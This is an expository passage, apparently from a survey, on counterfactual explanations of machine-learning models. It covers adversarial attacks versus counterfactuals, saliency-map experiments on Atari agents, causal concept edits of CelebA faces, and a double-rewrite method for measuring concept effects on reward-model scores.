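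Pawelczyk and colleagues prove upper limits on this distance for both attacks. The limits are lower when the original score is near the target, so borderline cases get the most similar answers. They also compare C-CHVAE, which produces explanations, with an attack called NAE. Both search through a generative model, a network that produces new data resembling its training data. If the two methods share a generator and encoder, and every field may change, they solve the same problem.

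The researchers checked the limits on three real data sets, and all of them held: Adult (48,842 people, predicting whether someone earns over $50,000), COMPAS (10,000 defendants, predicting bail decisions) and German Credit (1,000 applications). They then ranked the fields by how much each method changed them and measured how closely the rankings of two methods matched, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For a neural network on the Adult data, the nearest-input search scored 0.92 with the Carlini–Wagner attack and 0.93 with DeepFool, while C-CHVAE and NAE scored 0.98 with each other. Pairs with one method from each group matched less closely. C-CHVAE and DeepFool, for example, scored 0.63.

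These experiments used straight-line distance, whereas Wachter and colleagues recommend the weighted sum of absolute changes. With that measure, the lender's answer was to raise savings alone to £40,000, which DeepFool would not have found. The real data sets were also all tables. In a table, "hours worked per week" means the same thing whichever algorithm changes it, so an attack can return a readable explanation. Pawelczyk and colleagues ask whether people who issue counterfactual explanations are tricking their own models, a worry that seems overstated for tables. The close match between the methods fits Browne and Swift's view that the readability comes from the fields.

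### What people change when asked

If the search makes the wrong kind of edit to images, people's own edits may show what the right kind looks like. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) collected such edits for *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*. They trained a network on the MNIST digits until it classified 98.93% of the test images correctly, and picked 50 of its 107 mistakes at random. They showed 42 computer science students each of these images with its correct label and the program's label (5 and 3, for instance). The students could draw or erase pixels to help the program label the image correctly. Half were told to make the smallest changes needed.

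Four algorithms changed the same images. The first was Wachter and colleagues' search. CEM-PN and VLK add terms that pull the result towards realistic images, and Revise searches through a generative model. The first three made significantly smaller changes than the students, by both straight-line and absolute distance. Revise made larger changes than the students by absolute distance and did not differ reliably by straight-line distance. Students told to edit as little as possible made smaller edits than the other students, but still larger ones than the algorithms made.

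The network was also much more confident in the intended digit after the students' edits. Delaney and colleagues ran it repeatedly with different units switched off at random, and its average confidence was 0.94 for the students' versions, compared with 0.66 for VLK, 0.62 for Wachter and colleagues' search, 0.59 for CEM-PN and 0.33 for Revise. The searches stop soon after the output changes, whereas people keep editing until the digit looks like a clear example. Revise did better than the students on a measure of how well an image fits in among its nearest neighbours in the data, scoring 0.32 to their 0.06.

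In a pilot, five people did the same with 30 quick sketches of objects. The network had misclassified one sketch of a helicopter as a mushroom. People added rotor blades, while Revise found no answer and the other algorithms changed a few pixels with no visible effect.

Delaney and colleagues averaged all the human versions of each image before measuring them, which complicates the comparison. No student drew the average of the 42 drawings, and averaging may make a digit look more typical of its class. The students were also told what the labels were, but not what had misled the network. Their edits are therefore good evidence of what people mean by "more like a 5", and the study shows that the smallest edit that changes the output is usually something else. It doesn't show that the network made its mistake because the strokes the students added were missing, and no one tested whether the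 students' versions were more useful as explanations.

### Keeping the search among realistic images

Most recent methods for images try to stop the search from leaving the space of realistic images. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, do this by changing what the search can adjust. An encoder turns the image into a short list of numbers $z$, and a generator $G$ turns such a list back into an image. The search adjusts only the list, in small steps of size $\eta$,

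$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\, \nabla_z f(G(z))$$

until the classifier's output for the generated image reaches the desired value. Every image along the way comes from the generator, so if the generator produces only plausible digits, the search can't return a digit with invisible noise on it.

In an experiment on MNIST, researchers used a list of 64 numbers in place of the 784 pixels. Their classifier mistook one image of a 6 for a 0, giving "6" a probability of 0.15. Over 1,000 search steps, the stroke at the top left grew longer and the probability rose to 0.70. In other runs, a 4 became a 9 when its left prong curled over, and a 0 became an 8 when its middle narrowed. People can describe all of these changes. However, encoding the 6 and generating it again, before any search, had already raised the probability from 0.15 to 0.27. More than a fifth of the total increase therefore came from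 the generator's failure to reproduce the image exactly, not from the longer stroke.

*Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) still adjusts pixels and starts from a standard adversarial attack. At each step, the method adds random noise to the edited image, then cleans the image with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, before passing it to the classifier. The cleaning tends to remove faint adversarial patterns, so the attack has to find changes that survive it. A separate penalty discourages changes to "spurious" factors, which the researchers define as features that correlate with the label in the data but don't determine it. Finally, the method restores the original pixels outside the regions that needed to change.

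On photographs of celebrities' faces, this method changed a smile classifier's output for 97.85% of images, compared with 77.50% and 90.00% for two earlier methods, ACE and DiME. The edited images were also closer to real ones on a standard measure (3.9, against 5.9 and 15.8, where lower is better). For a classifier that separates cougars from cheetahs, the success rate was 100%, against 76.67% for ACE. GPT-4o, a commercial language model that also takes images, rated the results above the earlier methods' on seven of eight data sets, but the evaluation included no human raters.

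A realistic edit can still change a different concept from the one named in an explanation, or change several at once. Qiao and colleagues found that their edits to make faces look older or younger also altered more than five other attributes on average, and their smile edits altered more than two others. Methods that choose a named concept first and then edit it address this problem directly.

### What the filter leaves out

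A stricter filter can hide changes that would alter the classifier's decision, because the classifier has no such filter. Suppose the search on the made-up detector uses a generator that can vary only the coat's brightness, and the weights over the coat add up to +20. Each step of brightness then adds 20 to the score, so closing the gap of 10,000 would take 500 steps, but a pixel has only 255. The search correctly finds that no brighter coat would have got the pedestrian detected. But it misses the most striking fact about this detector, which is that a different change of only one step per pixel would have been enough.

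Someone who asks whether a brighter coat would have helped is asking about photographs that a camera could take of a street, so an image with scattered pixel changes that no street would ever produce is irrelevant to her question. This argument is close to Wachter and colleagues' point about possible worlds, and it seems to work well for her. It works less well for a person responsible for the detector's safety, because Browne and Swift's examples of printed attacks show that somebody can put such patterns in front of a camera on purpose.

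But the reply doesn't cover everything these methods filter out. When ACE made women's faces look older, it sometimes put dark patches on their chins. Qiao and colleagues trace this to a correlation between beards and age among the men in the data, and their method avoids the patches. The new images are better portraits, but if the classifier treats a shadow on the chin as a sign of age, then the patches were the explanation, and a person whose photograph has such a shadow would want to know. A shadowed chin is realistic. The method suppresses it because the researchers consider it the wrong reason for calling someone old, but the classifier may still be using it.

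Qiao and colleagues accept that a classifier may rely on spurious factors, but argue that changing them often gives no meaningful or actionable explanation. Their results suggest that this reliance is common. As they strengthened the penalty on spurious factors, they could change the output for a steadily smaller share of smile images, and they conclude that shortcuts had driven many of the earlier successes. Almost any extra constraint makes a search harder, so the fall alone is weaker evidence than they think. If they are right, the search without the penalty was finding true reasons for the classifier's outputs, and the penalty excluded some of them because they were bad reasons. Anyone checking a classifier for bad reasons should therefore also run the search without the penalty.

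## Pixel changes read as claims about objects: the Atari experiments

Researchers often explain game-playing programs in terms of objects, claiming, for instance, that a program aims at a gap in a wall or avoids an enemy. Their evidence is frequently a saliency map, a picture of which parts of the input most affect the output. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested whether these maps support such explanations. Their experiment is the usual citation for the claim that directly changing inputs misleads people about concepts.

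The programs, called agents, learn by reinforcement learning, which means playing a game repeatedly and adjusting a neural network to earn more points. At each step, the network takes in the screen's pixels and gives each possible action a number called a logit. The agent is more likely to take an action with a higher logit. Atari games suit this kind of test because, unlike with a real street, everything that determines the picture is in the computer's memory.

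### Making a map by blurring the screen

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made their maps by blurring. They blur a small area of the screen, run the network on the result and record how far the logits move. If $\pi_u(I)$ is the list of logits for the original screen and $\pi_u(I')$ the list for the blurred one, the saliency of that area is

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I') \rVert^2$$

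They repeat this for every fifth pixel across and down, then colour the screen according to the results. They make a second map in the same way for the network's estimate of how many points are still to come.

In a made-up example, an agent can move left, stay or move right:

| Blurred area | Left | Stay | Right | Saliency | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 | – | Right |
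| Ball | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.305 | Left |
| Displayed score | 1.0 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.5 | Right |

The displayed score is more salient than the ball, although blurring the score only strengthens the agent's preference for moving right. A saliency map collects the results of many input-level interventions and shows the size of each effect, but not whether the action changed, so it isn't itself a counterfactual explanation. Fernández-Loría and colleagues made the same point about SHAP.

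The blur also has no counterpart in the game. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. The program stores the positions of the ball, paddle and bricks, which make up the game state, and draws the screen from them. Atrey and colleagues describe a causal chain from game state to pixels to logits to action, and blurring intervenes on the pixels. No position of the ball would make the program draw a smudge. Since the training images contained no smudges, the network's response to one may be weak evidence of how it plays. Greydanus and colleagues interpret the blur as making the agent less certain where the ball is. A person would probably interpret it that way too, but the network may not respond to a smudged ball as it would to uncertainty about the ball's position.

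Other methods change the pixels differently. Jacobian maps use the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel. Object maps come from painting over a whole object in the background colour. This is closer to a change in the game, because a screen with an enemy painted out looks like a game with one enemy fewer. But the screen does not always match the state of the game. Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) point out in *Toybox* that the Atari console draws only some of its moving figures in each frame because its computing power is limited. An enemy can therefore be missing from an ordinary screen of Amidar, a maze game like Pac-Man, while it is still in play.

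### Distortions, preserved concepts and fat hands

Atrey and colleagues divide interventions on images into three classes, according to what changes:

| Class | Pixels | Game state | Concepts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Yes | No | No | Adding adversarial noise |
| Semantics-preserving | Yes | Yes | No | Reflecting the scene across a line of symmetry |
| Fat-hand | Yes | Yes | Yes | Moving the player to a new position |

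Most saliency maps rely on distortions. A fat-hand intervention is meant to change one variable but also changes other relevant ones. For example, moving the player in Amidar to test how it responds to a new location also changes its distance from every enemy.

The last two classes depend on which concepts the experimenter has in mind. Reflecting the wall in Breakout preserves the concept "there is a gap in the wall" but changes "the gap is on the left". If the paddle stays where it was, the reflection also changes how far the paddle is from the gap.

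The table has no separate row for an intervention that changes one concept and nothing else relevant. Such an intervention would have the same three entries as a fat-hand intervention and differ only in having no unwanted side effects. But counterfactual explanations need this kind of intervention, because a claim such as "The agent would have turned back if the enemy had been nearer" is about a change in a concept. The classification is therefore more useful for identifying unsuitable evidence than for describing suitable evidence.

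### Forty-six claims and three experiments

To see what people were inferring from saliency maps, Atrey and colleagues went through 90 papers that cited the main methods. They found 46 claims about agents in 11 of the papers. In all 46, researchers took the salient areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also proposed what the agent had learned or why it behaved as it did. Only 3 claims had more direct experimental evidence.

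In one of the three, researchers suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route. They added a pellet next to the route, and the agent went past without eating it. In another, a Space Invaders agent had succeeded by shooting from the left at a triangular formation of ships, and it kept doing so after researchers inverted the triangle. In the third, researchers thought an agent in the submarine game Seaquest hadn't learned to surface for air, so they watched more games and found that it mostly died of suffocation.

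Some of the other claims would be hard to test. One was that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues couldn't see what observation would show this to be false. They propose writing each claim in three parts: which concepts are salient, what the agent has learned to represent, and what behaviour results. The survey is small, and several claims often come from the same paper, so the percentages are only a rough guide to the field. But it does show that researchers regularly drew conclusions about objects from pixels without testing that inference.

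### Editing the game instead of the picture

Atrey and colleagues checked this with ToyBox, a set of reimplemented Atari games. An experimenter can pause a ToyBox game, export its state, change it and resume. The program then draws the new screen by its usual rules. Tosch and colleagues built ToyBox because the standard collection of Atari games for research didn't allow such tests. They trained 30 agents per game and found that the agents' performance was similar enough in the copies and the originals, and that their rankings were roughly the same.

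The tests rely on the fact that a trained network doesn't change between screens, so if the agent has learned to represent a concept, the saliency of that concept should follow a similar pattern whenever the state changes and the concept doesn't. Atrey and colleagues trained agents to play Breakout and Amidar with A2C, a standard algorithm, and made Jacobian, object and blur saliency maps of the altered states.

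In Breakout, a player who clears a whole column of bricks can send the ball through the gap to bounce between the ceiling and the top of the wall, which scores points quickly. Greydanus and colleagues had reported that their agent entered and left a "tunneling mode". They inferred this because the tunnel's location became salient from one frame to the next and stayed salient until the tunnel was finished. Atrey and colleagues tested the claim that salient bricks mean the agent has learned to recognise a partial tunnel and aim at it.

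They shifted the bricks sideways. The tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. The paddle was on the right, so the tunnel might have mattered only when it was near the paddle. To test this, they also moved the ball and paddle left, but the original pattern didn't return. The saliency seems to have depended on where the tunnel was on the screen, so the map doesn't support a general claim about tunnels.

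Atrey and colleagues' evidence consists only of pictures of saliency. They didn't measure whether the agent aimed the ball at the moved tunnel. Tosch and colleagues had tested the behaviour more directly, with an agent trained by a different algorithm, PPO. For each brick, they removed every other brick in its column, so that hitting the last one would complete a tunnel, and recorded how long the agent took to hit it. The agent cleared one central column very quickly and the column to its left a little more slowly, but most of the other bricks took about equally long. It appeared to send the ball to the same places whatever the wall looked like. Together, the two tests make it doubtful that agents of this kind aim at tunnels in general.

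Atrey and colleagues say that they could have produced all their tunnel images by editing pixels, since moving a row of bricks around a Breakout screen is easy. Editing pixels is therefore misleading only when it produces a screen that the game would not have drawn from the changed state.

**The displayed score.** In Amidar, the agent has to cover every passage of the maze while avoiding enemies. The score on the screen was often as salient as the agent's own figure, so perhaps the agent had learned to use it as a guide to its route. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways over the first 1,000 time steps, and averaged over 50 runs:

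- They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They replaced it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They fixed it at one number between 0 and 200.
- They started it at 3,000 and lowered it by 1 to 20 at every step.

All four alterations changed the points the agent earned, usually because it died early, and they damaged its play to different degrees. But the saliency of the score changed over time almost as it did in the unaltered game. Atrey and colleagues then correlated the change in points with the change in saliency over time. On the object maps, the correlations were only 0.274 for the resets, 0.142 for the random numbers, 0.041 for the fixed score and 0.119 for the falling score. They conclude that saliency "underdetermines" behaviour, meaning that the same saliency is compatible with quite different play.

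The paper calls these correlations insignificant for all but one intervention, but its appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. The correlations are still weak, and the largest accounts for less than 8% of the variation. When the agent died early, the researchers kept the points at their last value and set the saliency to zero, which may have produced some of the correlation.

The maps were not wrong about everything, though. They marked the displayed score as important, and changing it did change how the agent played. Atrey and colleagues draw the moral that correlation doesn't imply causation, but their experiment is decent evidence that the score had a causal effect. It leaves open what kind of effect. The agent may have used the score to keep its place in a memorised route, or unfamiliar numbers may simply have disrupted its play. (A score of 3,000 at the start of a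 game is a state that ordinary play never reaches, and Druce and colleagues found that even harmless-looking changes to Amidar made an agent play much worse.)

**The enemies.** Enemies close to the player looked more salient, which suggested that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and avoid them. Atrey and colleagues first recorded 1,000 frames of ordinary play and compared each enemy's saliency with its distance from the player. They then moved salient enemies closer and further away. These are the correlations, where a negative number means that nearer enemies were more salient:

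| Enemy | Object map, ordinary play | Object map, enemy moved | Blur map, ordinary play | Blur map, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

(The −0.298 is probably a misprint for −0.0298, since the p-value beside it, 0.35, fits only the smaller number.)

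Atrey and colleagues overstate their result when they say that saliency and distance are uncorrelated. In ordinary play, all five enemies were somewhat more salient on the blur maps when nearer, with very small p-values, so the impression that prompted the hypothesis had some basis. Most of the relationship disappeared when the experimenters moved the enemies. Distance would then be a sign of saliency but not a cause, like the vertical bars in Chalupka and colleagues' example. Enemy 1 may be an exception, with a correlation of −0.126 and a p-value of 0.01. The samples for the other four were smaller, so the test could have missed a weak effect.

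Again, the experiment measured saliency, not whether the agent avoided the enemies. Testing avoidance would have been harder. Tosch and colleagues concluded from watching the original Amidar that its enemies follow fixed loops, probably stored in a table. If someone moves an enemy next to the player in such a game, the enemy jumps back to its loop at the next step, so the agent never has to escape.

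### How much follows for counterfactual explanations

For one type of agent in two games, researchers could not infer claims about objects from the effects of changing pixels. This is enough to undermine the practice, found in the survey, of making such inferences without further tests. But pixel-level evidence doesn't always point to the wrong concept, since in the score test it pointed to something that did affect the agent.

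The experiment also didn't test the kind of counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed. Nobody searched for the smallest change to a screen that would make the agent choose another action, or checked what people concluded from such a change. Druce and colleagues give a broader warning, and their paper shares an author, David Jensen, with this one. It is reasonable to extend the result from saliency maps to nearest-input explanations, since both can rely on images that the game would never draw, but this is an argument by analogy.

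Greydanus and colleagues had already shown that saliency maps work well for a narrower question, whether an agent relies on particular pixels. They trained agents to copy an expert player and added a few "hint" pixels at the top of the screen. For some agents these pixels indicated the expert's most likely move, and for others they were random. The researchers couldn't tell which agents relied on the hints by watching them play, but the saliency maps showed a clear difference.

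They also asked 31 students which of two Breakout agents had the more robust strategy. The agent that didn't rely on hints was chosen by 35.5% of students with ordinary video and 58.1% with saliency maps. The students only had to conclude that the other agent's output depended on certain pixels in a fixed place. Saliency maps are evidence for this claim about input variables without any inference from pixels to an object, which a claim like "the agent aims at tunnels" requires.

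### Later tests of agents' saliency maps

The answer can depend on how the pixels are changed, even before anyone interprets them as objects. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) compared five methods of making these maps on 1,000 screens from each of four games. They covered the whole screen, then uncovered it about 1.2% at a time, starting with the pixels the map rated most salient. If a map identifies the important pixels, the agent's original output should return quickly, which gives the map a high score on their measure.

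One method makes its maps by blacking out patches. For the Pac-Man agent's estimate of its prospects, these maps scored 3.08 when the test also covered parts of the image in black, compared with 0.53 for random maps. When the test used random noise instead, they scored 0.54, below the random maps' 0.85. These maps therefore showed how sensitive the agent was to black patches and little else. No method did well on every version of the test.

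Huber and colleagues also object that Atrey and colleagues relied on manual inspection to form and verify their hypotheses. The objection is fair about the tunnel, but the score and enemy tests used measurements, even if people chose what to measure. In the benchmark, four of the five methods regularly highlighted the score, which is a good indicator of how well a game is going. The exception was a method designed to isolate what affects the choice of action. Displayed scores may therefore be salient so often because they affect the network's forecast of points more than its choice of move.

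*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) shows that a map can identify the right object and still suggest the wrong explanation. Its example is an agent that plays Pong, a simple tennis game with two paddles. The agent's map marked the ball and both paddles as important, which suggests that the agent aims the ball past its opponent. But when the researchers hid the opponent, the agent, which normally beat it easily, could no longer return the ball. An agent that was only aiming past its opponent should still be able to do that. More likely, the agent had learned to locate the ball from the opponent's paddle, which follows the ball.

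More recent work tries to make saliency maps usable by adding the checks that the early claims lacked. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add up the saliency over each object's pixels, and accept that these totals alone can't establish what an agent uses. They trained ten Breakout agents with each of four algorithms. About 60% of the saliency fell on the bricks in agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, compared with about 20% in those trained with A2C and PPO.

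Changing the colour of the bricks made the DQN and QR-DQN agents lose nearly all their points at some stages of training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of the agents. The difference in saliency between the algorithms also appeared with three other methods of making saliency maps.

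This is good evidence that some agents depended on the bricks' appearance and that the saliency maps had indicated which agents did. But the experiment compares algorithms that also differ in other ways, which might explain both the saliency and the failures. It also can't establish whether any of the agents recognised a tunnel, because recolouring a brick doesn't change the wall's shape.

Beylier and colleagues used a version of Pong with two balls to test a claim closer to behaviour. They gave trained agents 100 trials in which they could play only one of the balls. The agents most often went for the ball that had received more saliency, and swapping the balls' colours didn't change this preference.

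Researchers have also begun to design benchmarks that require testable claims. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) evaluates explanations of agents that play Crafter, a survival game. To test whether an explanation is faithful, it first turns the explanation into five verifiable hypotheses. This makes the kind of step that Atrey and colleagues recommended a routine part of evaluation.

A saliency map is easier to check when people already know how the system works. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, rebuilt the Atari console so that researchers can calculate gradients through a machine whose workings they know completely. Their versions of the console reproduced the memory and screens of 64 games exactly. In Space Invaders, the joystick moves the player's cannon, but the ordinary gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick was zero everywhere. The console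 stores the cannon's position as a whole number, and a gradient can't pass through a choice between whole numbers. Someone who relied on that gradient would wrongly conclude that the joystick has no effect on the screen. When Maier and colleagues replaced this step with a smooth approximation, the entire effect of pushing right appeared on the cannon. They haven't yet used the console to compare saliency methods or to study a trained agent.

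## Changing the concept itself: simulators, image generators and rewritten text

ToyBox draws a new screen whenever an experimenter moves an enemy, but photographs of faces and film reviews don't come from such a program. To find out how a classifier would have treated a grey-haired version of a face or a friendlier version of a review, someone first has to make that version.

The new version should differ from the original in the concept and in whatever follows from the concept, but in nothing else that the system responds to. Any other difference is an off-target change. The second of the four assumptions is that no off-target change affects the output. Researchers have three main ways of making the new version:

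| Method | What it needs | Where off-target changes come from |
|---|---|---|
| Render the scene again | A program that draws the input from the concepts | Differences between drawn and real scenes |
| Edit the image with a generative model | Many photographs labelled with the concepts | Attributes that go together in those photographs, and flaws in the generated images |
| Have a language model rewrite the text | An instruction in ordinary words | The rewriter's habits, such as correcting spelling |

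### Rendering the scene again

Parafita and Vitrià (2019), in *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution*, wanted to explain face classifiers but found no image generator that was good enough. They instead tested their method on 3D Shapes, a collection of 480,000 computer-drawn images of an object in a room. The collection contains every combination of six properties, including floor colour, wall colour and object shape, so one can see the same room with a different floor colour by looking up the right image.

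Parafita and Vitrià gave the properties an artificial causal structure. A coin toss assigned each image a hidden type, which influenced the floor colour but not the wall colour. The two colours together set the brightness of the image, and they discarded every image that was too bright or too dark. In the remaining images, a high value for the floor therefore tended to occur with a low value for the wall, so the wall colour also became a clue to the type, although the type did not influence it. They then trained a classifier to guess the type from the image.

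To explain why the classifier got one image wrong, Parafita and Vitrià set each property to each of its possible values, randomly redrew whatever depended on it, and averaged the classifier's output over 100 samples per value. Only changing the floor colour corrected the answer. They conclude that the floor colour caused the error, which seems right. Changing the floor colour usually changes the brightness too, as their causal structure requires, but changing the brightness alone did not correct the answer.

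Comparing two drawn images that differ only in the concept gives clean evidence about a classifier of drawn images. Suppose, though, that an engineer wants to explain a pedestrian detector that normally receives photographs, and renders the same street scene with a dark coat and then with a bright one. Both coats will look slightly artificial. If the artificiality shifts the detector's score by the same amount in both images, comparing them removes that shift, whereas comparing a rendered bright coat with a photographed dark one would not. But the detector may respond to coat brightness differently in rendered scenes than in photographs, in which case the result won't hold for photographs of real streets.

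### Why an edited face changes in other ways

Much of the research on face classifiers uses CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs labelled for 40 attributes, such as grey hair, glasses and smiling. A typical generator edits a photograph to match a list of requested attributes. It is trained so that other networks detect those attributes in the edited photograph and can't distinguish it from a real one.

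The grey-haired celebrities in the training photographs are mostly older, and the photographs don't show the same person with and without grey hair on the same day. Unless something in the training separates grey hair from age, a generator that adds wrinkles along with grey hair does well, because its images look like the grey-haired people in the collection. For the same reason, a generator could add make-up when asked for longer hair.

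Parafita and Vitrià give the extreme case of a woman with a moustache. A collection of celebrity photographs contains almost no such images, so training for realism penalises them. The generator may fail to add the moustache, or may remove features typical of women so that the moustache fits. One generator they examined, AttGAN, could make this edit, but its images got worse as they asked for more changes at once. They argue that a generator for counterfactuals must be able to draw any combination that an intervention could produce, however rare it is in the data. Realism causes off-target changes here because "realistic" means similar to the training photographs, although its purpose was to protect the search for the nearest input from adversarial noise.

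When Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022) edited faces through a ready-made generator in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, other attributes changed along with the intended one. They consider this an advantage because the new faces are more realistic and the method accounts for possible confounding between attributes. But confounding is a reason to hold the other attributes fixed. If age causes both grey hair and wrinkles, dyeing someone's hair grey doesn't give her wrinkles. An edit that adds both shows how the classifier treats a typical grey-haired person, rather than how grey hair alone affects its decision.

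*From Black-box to Causal-box* (Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim, 2025) describes two classifiers that judge whether faces are attractive. One responds to smiling and the other to another feature that always accompanies a smile in the data. That feature could be, for example, a backdrop that photographers use only for smiling portraits. The classifiers agree on every photograph, but if someone removes the smile and leaves the backdrop, only the first changes its output. A generator trained on these photographs may well replace the backdrop when it removes the smile. Both classifiers would then change their output, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that both respond to smiles.

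### Deciding what should follow from a change

Some accompanying changes are correct. If a woman had been thirty years older, her hair might well have been grey. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) uses two models. A structural causal model of the attributes determines what else changes when one of them does, and a generator called StarGAN then redraws the photograph with the new attributes.

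The researchers built the causal model from CelebA's labels. They used a program to find attributes that depended on one another and a language model to suggest the direction of each link. In places they overrode the data. For example, age and gender are correlated in CelebA, but the researchers judged this to be an accident of how the dataset was collected and made the two independent in the model.

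One of their examples is a photograph of a woman whom a classifier labels young. They asked whether it would have labelled her old if she had been old. In their causal model, age affects grey hair and glasses, so they generated four older versions of her, one for each combination of the two. The classifier still labelled her young in the version with neither grey hair nor glasses, and labelled her old in the other three. The probability that it would have labelled her old is therefore the probability that she would have had grey hair, glasses or both, which is 0.121 in the causal model. If we instead treat the attributes as independent, making her older doesn't change her hair colour or give her glasses, so the probability is 0.

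The 0.121 depends heavily on who is in CelebA. According to the equation for grey hair, only about 7% of young women without grey hair would have it if they were old. The rest of the 0.121 comes from glasses. Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge that grey hair is rare in CelebA and suggest adjusting the equation to match the general population.

Their experiment on make-up covers a whole group of people. It takes young women without make-up whom a second classifier calls unattractive, and estimates how likely adding make-up is to change the output to "attractive":

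| Treatment of the attributes | Probability that the output changes |
|---|---|
| The researchers' causal model | 0.410 |
| All causal models that fit the data and the causal links | 0.401 to 0.442 |
| Attributes independent | 0.353 |

In the causal model, make-up affects whether a person appears to have a pointed nose or arched eyebrows, so some of the new images have these features too. Treating the attributes as independent omits these effects. Most of the difference between 0.353 and 0.410 probably comes from the noses, since a pointed nose alone changed the output with probability 0.350 for young women, compared with 0.034 for arched eyebrows.

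The middle row is a range because data and causal links don't determine what would have happened to a particular person. Suppose, to simplify the numbers in an example from Hwang and colleagues, that 60% of people appear to have high cheekbones when they smile and 30% when they don't. A smiling woman appears to have them, and we want the probability that she would also appear to have them without the smile. If how a person's cheekbones look without a smile is independent of how they look with one, the probability is 0.3. If everyone who appears to have high cheekbones without a smile also appears to have them with one, it is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. We can't tell which assumption is true from photographs of different people.

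If a classifier calls a person attractive whenever she smiles or has high cheekbones, the probability that it would still have called a given smiling woman attractive without the smile could be 0.3 or 0.5. Hwang and colleagues prove that such probabilities can be determined from the data only if the classifier uses nothing affected by the changed concept, apart from the concept itself. The range of possible probabilities is narrow for make-up, but Bjøru and colleagues warn that it can run from 0 to 1 for rare combinations of attributes.

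### What the generator adds

Even a perfect causal model only supplies the list of attributes, and the generator may still produce an image that doesn't match it. StarGAN's training checks every listed attribute, which somewhat encourages the generator to keep age and grey hair separate, but it doesn't check unlisted ones. If a listed and an unlisted attribute happen to occur together in the data, the generator may change both, and the explanation will name only the listed one.

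CelebA's age label causes a subtler problem because it has only two values, young and not young. When StarGAN has to keep a person young, it may redraw her as a typical young person, which makes someone near the boundary look younger. If the requested edit was to add glasses and this age shift changes the classifier's output, the change will be wrongly attributed to the glasses.

Bjøru and colleagues assume that the effect is negligible in their examples, and they inspected the images to check that the generator keeps attributes separate. They found that giving people grey hair changed the output from young to old with probability 0.318 (0.580 for men and 0.181 for women). They presume that the collection contains too few grey-haired people for the generator to draw grey hair well, and say that poor image quality may have contributed to the changed output for one man. Poor image quality could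 also have contributed to the group results.

A simple control would be to pass each photograph through the generator with its attributes unchanged and measure how often the classifier's output changes. Regeneration alone shifted the output for Goldwasser and Hooker's handwritten 6. Researchers could then compare the edited face with the regenerated one instead of the original photograph, so that both images had been through the generator. A method for text uses nearly the same idea.

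### The naive comparison and the single rewrite

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) set out to measure how concepts such as positive sentiment, length or helpfulness affect the scores from reward models. A reward model is a network that scores responses to a prompt, and developers use the scores to train language models towards responses that people prefer. For a given concept, let $w = 1$ if a response has it and $w = 0$ if not, and let $R(x, y)$ be the reward model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$.

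The naive method averages the rewards of the $n_1$ responses that have the concept and subtracts the average for the $n_0$ that don't:

$$\hat{\tau}_{\text{naive}} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,w^i=1} R(x^i,y^i) - \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,w^i=0} R(x^i,y^i)$$

If negative reviews tend to contain more typos, this mixes the effect of sentiment with the effect of typos, and collecting more reviews doesn't separate them.

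A better method is to instruct a language model to rewrite each response, reversing the sentiment and changing nothing else, and then compare the rewards for the original and the rewrite. Reber and colleagues used GPT-4o, which usually reverses the sentiment but often makes other changes too. For example, it nearly always corrects typos.

Their remedy is to rewrite the text a second time, back to its original sentiment, and to compare the two rewritten versions. Suppose that sentiment has no effect on the reward, that a clean review scores 5 and one with typos scores 4, and that the rewriter always fixes typos. A positive review with typos then goes through these stages:

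| Version | Sentiment | Typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Positive | Yes | 4 |
| Rewrite | Negative | No | 5 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Positive | No | 5 |

Subtracting the rewrite's reward from the original's gives −1, which wrongly suggests that positive sentiment lowers the reward. Subtracting the rewrite's reward from that of the rewrite of the rewrite gives the correct value, 0.

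For a negative review with typos, the single rewrite errs in the other direction. The original scores 4 and the positive rewrite scores 5, so positive sentiment appears to add 1 point. These errors cancel on average if typos are equally common in positive and negative reviews. Suppose half the reviews are positive, and 30% of the positive ones and 10% of the negative ones have typos. The naive method gives 4.7 − 4.9 = −0.2, the single rewrite gives 0.5 × (−0.3) + 0.5 × 0.1 = −0.1, and the double rewrite still gives 0.

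### The double-rewrite estimator and its assumptions

Write $\text{Re}(y, w)$ for the rewrite of $y$ that gives the concept the value $w$, and leave out the prompt, which stays the same. For each response, the estimator computes

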